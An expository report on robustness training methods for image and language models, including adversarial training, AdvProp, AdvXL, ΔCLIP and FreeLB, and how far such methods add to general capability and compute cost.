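# Robustness techniques in frontier model training: what was adopted and what it added to capability

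## Robustness techniques and what counts as adoption

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps performing when someone attacks its inputs, noise or damage corrupts them, or they come from conditions unlike those in training. Over a little more than a decade, researchers have developed many training methods to improve it, first mostly for image classifiers and later for language models. Some of these methods also improve results on ordinary inputs, and developers of leading models may adopt them for that reason alone. Capability spillover is the gain in general performance that a method developed for robustness brings to mainstream models.

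If robustness methods also raise general capability, then funding robustness research as safety work speeds up capability progress too. The size of this spillover therefore matters to funders.

### Attacks, corruptions and changed conditions

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person could not see the change, but it made GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, label the panda a gibbon. The example became standard, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still use it in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field.

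Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness largely to the way small changes add up across many inputs. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of *n* inputs by a small amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs, so changing each by 0.007 raises the sum by more than 1,000 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are of similar size, they typically shift the sum by less than three times the average weight. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack in both testing and training.

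Corruptions are disturbances to a model's input that no attacker designed. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a damaged version of the test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection used to compare image classifiers. The photographs are damaged in 15 ways, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. According to *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), classifiers of the period got 22% of the ordinary photographs wrong and 64% of the damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also formally distinguished corruption robustness, which is average performance over disturbances that occur in the world, from adversarial robustness, which is performance under the worst disturbance of a limited size, tailored to the model. Most later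 work follows this distinction.

Under distribution shift, the data a model is used on differ from its training data, though nobody has altered them. One of the ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains tissue slides from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. A standard network reached 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the hospitals it was trained on and 70.3% on slides from a hospital that was not in its training data. The shift may not account for the whole gap, because the two figures come from different slides and those from the new hospital may be harder. Accuracy also varied by several points between repeated training runs.

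Success against one kind of disturbance carries over poorly to the others. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial disturbances often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts. They also pointed out a trap in the usual way of keeping score. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted score, but only because it was more accurate to begin with. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

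$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the standard and the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach. Without a correction of this sort, almost any improvement in general accuracy passes for an improvement in robustness.

### Ordinary training and adversarial training

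Training adjusts a model's parameters θ, also called its weights, to reduce a loss *L*, a number that measures how far the model's output for an input *x* is from the correct answer *y*. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss over the data distribution 𝒟:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Adversarial training places an attacker inside the expectation. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the objective is

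$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here δ is the perturbation and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For images, 𝒮 usually contains every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a fixed limit ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains a model to withstand it. The formula is attractive because a low value guarantees that no permitted attack succeeds, since even the worst permitted change leaves the loss small.

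For a neural network, though, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step starts from the image produced by the previous step, except the first, which starts from a random point within the limit. With the weights fixed, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Finally, the projection Π moves any pixel beyond the limit back to the limit.

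For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. If a pixel's original value is 120, its random starting value is 125 and the gradient always points upwards, the first step takes it to 127. The second takes it to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, where it stays for the remaining steps. After the last step, the network makes one normal training update on the altered image, paired with the correct label. The method needs a lot of computation because seven gradient computations precede the one that changes the weights.

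Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single step of the full size ε. This takes much less compute than PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that when the limit ε is large, a network can overfit to the single-step attack and remain defenceless against PGD. Their argument that PGD comes close to the true worst case is empirical. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This makes a much stronger gradient-based attack unlikely but does not rule one out.

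This set-up gives two measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack of a stated strength. Reports of robust accuracy need to specify the attack because the result depends on it. One of the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and a robust accuracy of 56.1% against the single-step attack but 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes adversarial training of this type as the dominant defence.

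In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, which is meant to produce realistic output, not resistance to altered inputs. GANs are easily confused with adversarial training because Goodfellow also led the 2014 work that introduced them and both objectives have a min-max form. When developers of an image generator list an "adversarial loss", they usually mean a GAN loss, which is not evidence that they used robustness research.

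### Six families of technique

Input-space adversarial training, the method just described, perturbs the input. Five other families of techniques share its aim or its mathematics but perturb something else or choose the perturbation differently.

Perturbed embeddings carry the idea over to text. A language model receives tokens (words or pieces of words), and nobody can change a word by one hundredth. The model does, however, represent each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers, and a vector can move by any amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, took the embeddings of a whole text and moved them together by a distance ε in the direction that most reduced the probability of the correct label:

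$$r_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat{\theta}),$$

where *s* stands for the embeddings and θ̂ for the current parameters, which stay fixed during the calculation. They first normalised the embeddings to a common scale, because training could otherwise have made the perturbation negligible simply by enlarging them.

Corruption-style augmentation trains a network on altered copies of the data without searching for the worst-case alteration. AugMix, developed by Hendrycks and colleagues, passes an image through three random chains of simple operations such as rotation, blends the three results with random weights, and mixes the blend with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network if its predictions for the original and two such altered copies diverge. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded every operation that overlapped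 with the corruptions in the ImageNet-C test, so that it would measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. They did this because earlier researchers had found that networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on.

Another family of techniques modifies the model's weights. Weight averaging combines several trained versions of a model by averaging their parameters. Weight perturbation shifts the parameters during training, either at random or in the direction that most raises the loss, so that the finished model depends less on their exact values. Zhao and colleagues list both variants among adversarial training tools, and *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes a random variant used specifically to improve robustness against adversarial examples.

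Worst-group data weighting responds to the fact that a good average can conceal a group on which a model fails. On another of the datasets of Koh and colleagues, in which the task is to recognise toxic online comments, standard models scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst-served demographic group. The best-known remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It replaces the average loss by the loss of the worst-off group:

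$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the data distribution of group *g*. The aim is to do well under any mixture of the groups that a model might meet. Since the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups, no mixture can be worse than the worst group alone, and it is enough to minimise the loss there.

Training on attack prompts is a technique used for chat assistants. Human testers or automated programs write prompts designed to make an assistant break its rules, and developers then train the assistant on those prompts together with the answers they want. This normally happens in post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour after pretraining, the first large run on broad data. The attacker can type any text, so there is no small perturbation limit ε. Instead, the variety of attacks the developer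 has collected determines what the training covers.

### Origin and adoption

A recipe is the full set of data, objectives, augmentations and optimisation steps that go into a model. A frontier model is one at or near the best general performance of its time, image models included. Whether a method in a frontier recipe counts towards capability spillover depends first on where the method came from, and there are three classes of origin:

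- **Devised for robustness.** The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues is a plain case, as is Group DRO.
- **Devised for accuracy and robustness together.** Goodfellow and colleagues offered their single-step adversarial training as a way to lower ordinary test error as well as to resist attacks.
- **Devised for something else and later found to help robustness.** AutoAugment, an automated search for augmentations that raise accuracy on a given task, is an example. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the average error from 29.0% to 26.0%, even without the operations that resembled the test corruptions.

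A gain from a method devised for robustness counts fully as spillover from robustness research. If the method was also meant to improve accuracy from the start, only part of the gain counts, and if it originated outside robustness research, none of the gain does.

Perturbed embeddings fit best, though imperfectly, among the methods devised for both accuracy and robustness. Their mathematics comes directly from research on adversarial examples, but they were meant to improve accuracy, not to defend against attacks. Because an attacker who can only type words cannot supply a perturbed embedding, Miyato and colleagues proposed their method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", that is, of keeping it from fitting its training examples too closely.

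Adoption has five grades, which differ in the evidence that each requires.

| Grade | What places a method there |
|---|---|
| In a released frontier recipe | The developer's own paper, documentation or code shows the method in the training of a released frontier model |
| Adopted, then dropped | An earlier frontier recipe includes the method, and a successor omits or replaces it |
| Tried and rejected | A developer reports testing the method for a frontier model and leaving it out |
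| Academic only | Research papers use the method, and the published frontier recipes do not |
| Unknown | The developer keeps the recipe secret, or discloses too little of it to tell |

The distinction between "tried and rejected" and "academic only" is the least certain, because developers seldom publish failed trials. Companies have probably tested some seemingly academic methods without reporting it. Other methods may never have had a fair test at scale. Wang, Li and colleagues observed in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that work on adversarial training had mostly been limited to small networks and small, low-resolution datasets. If a developer describes a model's architecture but little of its training, the omission of a robustness method is not evidence either way, so the grade is "unknown".

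Even the highest grade does not show how much a method contributed, because developers can carry a step over from an older recipe without testing it again. Measuring the step's effect on the finished model requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds only that step.

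## Adversarial training on images: the gain in accuracy and the cost in compute

Training a classifier on images altered by an attack usually makes it worse at recognising ordinary ones. Xie, Tan and colleagues measured this loss in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), using EfficientNets, a family of Google image classifiers that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. B3's accuracy on ImageNet was 81.7% after ordinary training and 78.2% after training only on images altered by five steps of PGD, which could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. B7 lost less, falling from 84.5% to 83.5%.

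The order of training affected accuracy. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues trained on attacked images for the first 175 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and on ordinary images after that. B3 recovered to 81.5%, slightly below its accuracy with ordinary training alone, but B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above. The larger network apparently learned something useful from the attacked images.

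### The theoretical case for a trade-off

Some researchers have argued that robustness must cost accuracy whatever the training method. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved it for an artificial problem with two classes. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

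With *p* = 0.95, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. Each weak feature is nearly useless on its own, because its mean η*y* is tiny next to its random variation. But the average of all *d* weak features varies far less, and its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time if η is 3/√*d*. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

This reliance is easy to exploit. An attacker who may move every feature by 2η can shift the mean of each weak feature from η*y* to −η*y*. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03 and the attacker needs a change of only 0.06, which hardly affects a strong feature of size 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that against such an attacker, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

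$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For *p* = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked inputs. When an attacked input has a correct strong feature, its weak features point to the other class, so it looks exactly like an ordinary member of that class whose strong feature is wrong. A highly accurate classifier has to follow the weak features to get those ordinary inputs right, so it gets the attacked input wrong. More training data cannot help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

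It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs, because the distribution was constructed to contain the conflict between accuracy and robustness, and people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. But in their own experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss.

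The theorem also covers only a single classifier that must do well on both ordinary and attacked images. It leaves open whether training on attacked images can help a network that is tested only on ordinary ones.

For developers who do want both, the balance is partly a matter of choice. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

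$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The TRADES training method trades one against the other. An entry based on it won an adversarial vision contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, ahead of about 2,000 other submissions, and the method became a common choice for training robust classifiers.

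### AdvProp

Xie and colleagues trained on attacked images to raise clean accuracy rather than robustness. Earlier work had mixed attacked and ordinary images in the same training run, but on large datasets this generally lowered clean accuracy. When Xie and colleagues tried it on ResNets, an older family of classifiers, clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and by 1.4 points for the much larger ResNet-200.

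They blamed batch normalisation, a step inside many image networks. For each batch of training images, a normalisation layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a scale and an offset that the network learns. The means and standard deviations differ between attacked and ordinary images, so if a batch contains both, the layer normalises with statistics that fit neither.

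Their method, AdvProp (short for adversarial propagation), gives the network a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers. Each training update goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of ordinary images and attack them with PGD, running the network with its auxiliary layers.
2. Pass the ordinary images through the network with the main normalisation layers and compute the loss.
3. Pass the attacked images through the same network with the auxiliary layers and compute the loss.
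4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

Each set of normalisation layers learns from only one kind of image, while all the other weights learn from both. After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers, which had added 0.5% to B7's parameter count, so the finished network is the same size and speed as an ordinary one.

Xie and colleagues tried four attack strengths for each EfficientNet, from a single step with a limit of 1 to five steps with a limit of 4. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The last column compares ordinary training with the best of the four strengths. For B3, the best was one of the two intermediate strengths.

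| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, 1 step | AdvProp, 5 steps | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 | +0.3 |
| B1 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.2 | +0.4 |
| B2 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.3 | +0.2 |
| B3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 | +0.2 |
| B4 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 | +0.3 |
| B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 | +0.6 |
| B6 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 84.8 | +0.6 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 | +0.7 |

The gains on the small networks are weak evidence. A gain of 0.2 points is 100 of the 50,000 test images, and Xie and colleagues picked the best attack strength on the same images they used for the score. B0 lost accuracy under the strongest attack. The results for B5 to B7 are stronger evidence, because every attack strength improved all three networks by at least 0.4 points.

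Adversarial training raised the ImageNet accuracy of an enlarged network, B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%, the highest reported until then without extra training data. This slightly exceeded the accuracy of a network that had 9.4 times as many parameters and was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

AdvProp helped much more on difficult images. B7's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, fell from 59.4% to 52.9%. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel, rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

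Part of AdvProp's gain overlaps with the gain from ordinary augmentation. All the networks in the table used AutoAugment, including those trained without AdvProp. With a simpler recipe that used neither, B7 reached 84.0%. Adding AutoAugment alone raised this by 0.5 points, AdvProp alone by 0.9, and both together by 1.2. On B0, the two together added 0.3 points, less than AutoAugment alone.

The separate normalisation layers also mattered less on big networks than the original explanation suggests. B7 reached 85.1% when trained on a mix of clean and adversarial images with shared normalisation layers, 0.1 points below AdvProp with the same attack. Xie and colleagues attributed the better result than in earlier experiments to stronger networks and gentler attacks, since those experiments had allowed pixel changes of up to 16. The separate layers still clearly reduced B7's corruption error,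 which was 56.0% without them.

In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (2022), Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal of DeepMind later tested the idea on a different type of network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They found that a few separate trainable parameters for each kind of image could replace separate batch statistics, and that 768 extra parameters out of 86 million were enough. Their best version reached 83.76% on ImageNet, 1.12 points above ordinary training. None of the three had worked on AdvProp, so their result independently confirms its effect.

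### The cost of AdvProp

Suppose one forward-and-backward pass on one image costs one unit. Ordinary training needs one pass per image. AdvProp with *n* attack steps needs *n* passes to build the attacked image, one to learn from it and one to learn from the original. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, therefore write the cost of an epoch over *N* images as

$$\text{cost}=(n+2)\,N.$$

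This is 3 times the cost of ordinary training for a one-step attack and 7 times for a five-step attack.

A developer could try to offset the extra compute by training a smaller network. Xie and colleagues point out that B6 with AdvProp is more accurate than ordinary B7 and needs about half the computation per pass. The table below combines their accuracy figures with training compute calculated from the formula, assuming the same number of epochs for each network.

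| | Ordinary B7 | B6 with AdvProp, 1 step | B6 with AdvProp, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 84.5% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Cost of one pass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passes per training image | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Training cost | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Cost of classifying one image in use | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The smaller network thus takes more compute to train than B7 and saves compute only when people use it. The version that takes 1.5 times B7's training compute is only 0.1 points better, which is practically a tie. The formula overstates the training compute somewhat, because an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. If an attack step therefore takes a third less compute than a full pass, the two training figures fall to about 1.3 and 2.7 times B7's.

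Whether B6 saves computation overall depends on how many images it classifies after training. A forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a forward-and-backward pass, so B6 saves about a sixth of one B7 training pass on each image. On the simple count, the extra computation for training is half of B7's training computation for the one-step version and 2.5 times B7's for the five-step version. To make up for it, B6 would have to classify 3 or 15 times as many images, respectively, as it processed in training. For every 100 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, that is about 380 million images for the one-step version and 1.9 billion for the five-step version. A large online service could easily classify that many, but a research group would have little reason to do the extra training.

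The same compute could instead go toward training a larger ordinary network. Ordinary B8 reached 84.8%, the same accuracy as B6 trained with AdvProp's five-step attack. B7 takes about twice as much compute per pass as B6, so training B6 with AdvProp would take less compute than training ordinary B8 only if B8 took more than 3.5 times as much per pass as B7. That would be a much bigger increase than the one from B6 to B7.

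Mei and colleagues tested whether AdvProp improves accuracy when it gets no more compute than ordinary training. ResNet-50 reached 76.2% in 105 epochs of ordinary training. AdvProp raised this to 77.0% with five attack steps and 77.5% with one, but used 7 and 3 times the compute. When they shortened AdvProp's training to match the ordinary budget, accuracy fell to 66.8% for the five-step version, which ran for 15 epochs, and 73.9% for the one-step version, which ran for 35.

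This test puts AdvProp at a disadvantage, because a network that has seen the data only 15 times has not finished learning. Mei and colleagues do not report the reverse comparison, in which ordinary training would get 3 or 7 times as many epochs, so some of AdvProp's apparent gain could come from longer training.

Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of the images, with a single step each. It also reuses the attack's gradient computation to update the weights, and it trains for 87 epochs instead of 105 so that its total compute matches that of ordinary training. With this budget, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 each gained 0.3 points of accuracy on clean images, and ResNet-101 gained nothing. On COCO, a standard test of object detection, the score stayed at 35.8. On damaged images, ResNet-152's mean corruption error fell from 52.3% to 49.8%. At equal compute, then, most of the gain in clean accuracy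 disappears, but a moderate gain in robustness to corruption remains.

One-step attacks, which need the least compute, may not work on newer networks either. When Rebuffi and colleagues tried two one-step methods on their vision transformer, its accuracy on clean images ended more than a percentage point lower than with ordinary training. They suspect that the network became so robust to one-step attacks that it learned nothing more from the attacked images. Their successful runs used two steps, which by the formula takes 4 times as much compute as ordinary training.

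### Robust training on a billion images

AdvProp gives up robustness to improve clean accuracy. Other researchers still aimed for robustness and tested whether larger networks and more data would reduce the loss in clean accuracy. This again required a lot of compute, which Wang and colleagues reduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) by splitting training into two stages, a method they call AdvXL.

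The long first stage saves compute by training the network on small versions of the images with weak attacks. The short second stage uses full-resolution images and stronger attacks, which take more compute. In trials with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, shrinking the first-stage images from 224 to 112 pixels a side cut computation by 75% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage left robust accuracy unchanged. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

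A dataset of a billion web images has captions but no class labels, so Wang and colleagues used the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They kept the text encoder fixed and trained the image encoder to match each attacked image with its own caption.

Wang and colleagues' largest network has about one billion parameters. It trained first on 5.12 billion samples, at 84 pixels a side, from DataComp-1B, a web dataset of about 1.3 billion captioned images. It then trained on 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. On ImageNet, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. The most robust earlier network had scored 78.9% and 59.6%. Training the new network took about 12 times as much compute as training the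 earlier one, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without the two-stage design.

The network also resisted types of attack it was not trained on. When the attacker could distribute a fixed total change across the pixels in any way, instead of changing each pixel by at most 4, the network's accuracy was 70.4% under one measure of the total and 46.7% under another. These were about 14 and 13 points above the previous records.

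Safety funders provided some of the support. Open Philanthropy donated to the work, as it had to Fast AdvProp, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, was among those that provided computing.

### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training probably lowered this billion-parameter network's accuracy on ordinary images, but the size of the loss at this scale is unknown because Wang and colleagues did not include a network with the same architecture and data trained without attacks. Their network scored 83.9% on ordinary images, while the ordinary EfficientNet-B8, which has 88 million parameters and learned from ImageNet alone, scored 84.8%. This comparison is rough because the two networks differ in architecture and training.

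A better comparison exists at a smaller scale. The gain that Rebuffi and colleagues report for their best ViT-B/16 implies that ordinary training gave 82.6% clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues list an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 from the same DeepMind work at 76.6% clean accuracy, about 6 points lower, and 53.5% robust accuracy. The two papers may have used different samples of test images, so the gap could be off by a few tenths of a point.

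This is much more than the single point that B7 lost, although both networks trained against changes of up to 4. The kind of attack probably explains part of the difference. AdvProp used targeted attacks, which push each image towards one particular wrong label. DeepMind used untargeted attacks, which are harder to defend against because they succeed with any wrong label.

Stronger attacks in training also lowered clean accuracy in Wang and colleagues' trials. When they raised the number of attack steps in the second stage from one to three, ViT-B/16's robust accuracy rose from 50.6% to 52.5%, but its clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%. Larger networks and more data improved both figures. Moving from ViT-B/16 on ImageNet to ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B raised clean accuracy from 73.0% to 83.3% and robust accuracy from 52.5% to 68.2%. Ordinary training also improves with scale, so these results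 do not show that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training is closing.

### Robust image encoders for language models

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to image encoders that supply language models with vision. In *Double Visual Defense*, they used adversarial training from the start on a CLIP model, ΔCLIP. Wang was also the first author of AdvXL, and the team came from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The image encoder processed about 5.8 billion samples in three stages, as the resolution rose from 112 to 336 pixels and the number of attack steps from two to four. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

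Earlier defences had taken a finished CLIP model and briefly trained it on attacked ImageNet images, which preserved accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it elsewhere. In a standard test of recognising car models, one such model, TeCoA, scored 37.8%, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's original CLIP and 91.7% for ΔCLIP. Without training on ImageNet's labels, ΔCLIP reached 74.8% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 60.0% under attack with a limit of 4. A version of OpenAI's CLIP at the same resolution scored 76.6% on clean images and 0% under attack.

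Adversarial training probably reduced accuracy by more than the small difference in these numbers, because ΔCLIP is a larger network than OpenAI's and learned from a larger dataset. An ordinary network of ΔCLIP's size, trained on the same data, would probably have scored higher than 74.8%. ΔCLIP was also far behind OpenAI's model on some tests. It classified 37.8% of satellite images correctly, against 61.4% for OpenAI's model.

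The team then built ΔCLIP into LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images by feeding an encoder's output to a language model. On ordinary images, the ΔCLIP version scored slightly lower in most tests than a LLaVA with OpenAI's encoder. On VQAv2, a common set of questions about photographs, it scored 75.9% against 76.6%. Under attack, the ΔCLIP version answered 59.6% correctly, while a LLaVA with an ordinary encoder answered 0.3% correctly.

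A second defence was to attack the images while LLaVA learned to follow instructions. Training against the strongest attacks, with a limit of 8, raised the score at that limit from 41.1% to 52.4%, but the score on clean images fell to 69.4%. The same training failed completely when Wang and colleagues tried it on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, which suggests that a developer cannot simply add this kind of robustness at the end of training.

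### How far scale can go

Even these large runs leave a wide gap between clean and robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how much of it more compute could close. The team, also at Lawrence Livermore, worked with CIFAR-10, where the small images make hundreds of training runs affordable. They generated most of the training images artificially, and fitted a formula to the results that predicts the loss under attack from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training images *D*. For synthetic images of perfect quality it reduces to

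$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and *E* is the loss that remains however large they become. For lower-quality images, *B* and *E* are larger.

The formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network with 79 million parameters and more data beat it by about a point for the same training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about 3 points above the record, and 93.68% clean accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers get nearly all CIFAR-10 images right, so robustness still lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points, even after training on 500 million samples.

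The formula also implies a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had changed the picture so much that it no longer clearly showed the original object, and in some cases showed a different one. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Only three people took part, all from the team that built the network, but the result suggests that part of the remaining error comes from invalid test images.

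Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the trend by almost nine orders of magnitude and could be badly wrong. Much of the compute goes to the attacks, since the usual ten steps make each training update take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, because scale alone would require too much compute even for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

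## Perturbed word embeddings: experiments from BERT to chat models

Text has no equivalent of an imperceptible change to a pixel, since altering one letter can turn "bad" into "sad". Even a harmless misspelling can change a language model's input considerably. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, tends to keep a common word whole but may break a misspelt one into several unrelated pieces. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared random changes to characters with the removal of whole words and found that, at the same rate of damage, the character changes altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much.

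Adversarial training also needs the correct answer to stay the same after the attack. A slightly altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda, but changing one word can reverse the verdict of a film review. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a word's meaning depends on its context, so researchers could not reliably make harmless substitutions without human checks. Their paper, *FreeLB*, therefore perturbed the word embeddings instead, as Miyato and colleagues had done in 2016. Like AdvProp for images, the method was meant to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs.

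### FreeLB

BERT and its stronger successor RoBERTa are language models that learn in pretraining to fill in hidden words. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. Zhu and colleagues used FreeLB only for fine-tuning. Each training update goes as follows:

1. Add a small random perturbation δ to the embeddings of the text.
2. Run the model and compute, in a single backward pass, the gradient of the loss for the weights and for δ.
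3. Store the gradient for the weights, and move δ a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are *K* stored gradients, then average them and update the weights once.

The move in the third step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right),$$

where *g* is the gradient for δ and α the step length. The projection Π shortens δ if its total length exceeds ε. This is PGD with a limit on the perturbation as a whole, where the image attacks limited each pixel. Ordinary PGD training uses only the final perturbation to update the weights and wastes the weight gradients that it could have collected on the way. FreeLB uses all of them, so the model learns from *K* different perturbations for about *K* times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning.

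Fine-tuning usually includes dropout, which switches off a random set of units at each pass. If the set changes between steps of the attack, each step is computed on a different network. Zhu and colleagues found that FreeLB worked better when the same units stayed off throughout an update. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's score from 67.6 to 69.3 with changing sets and to 71.1 with the set held fixed.

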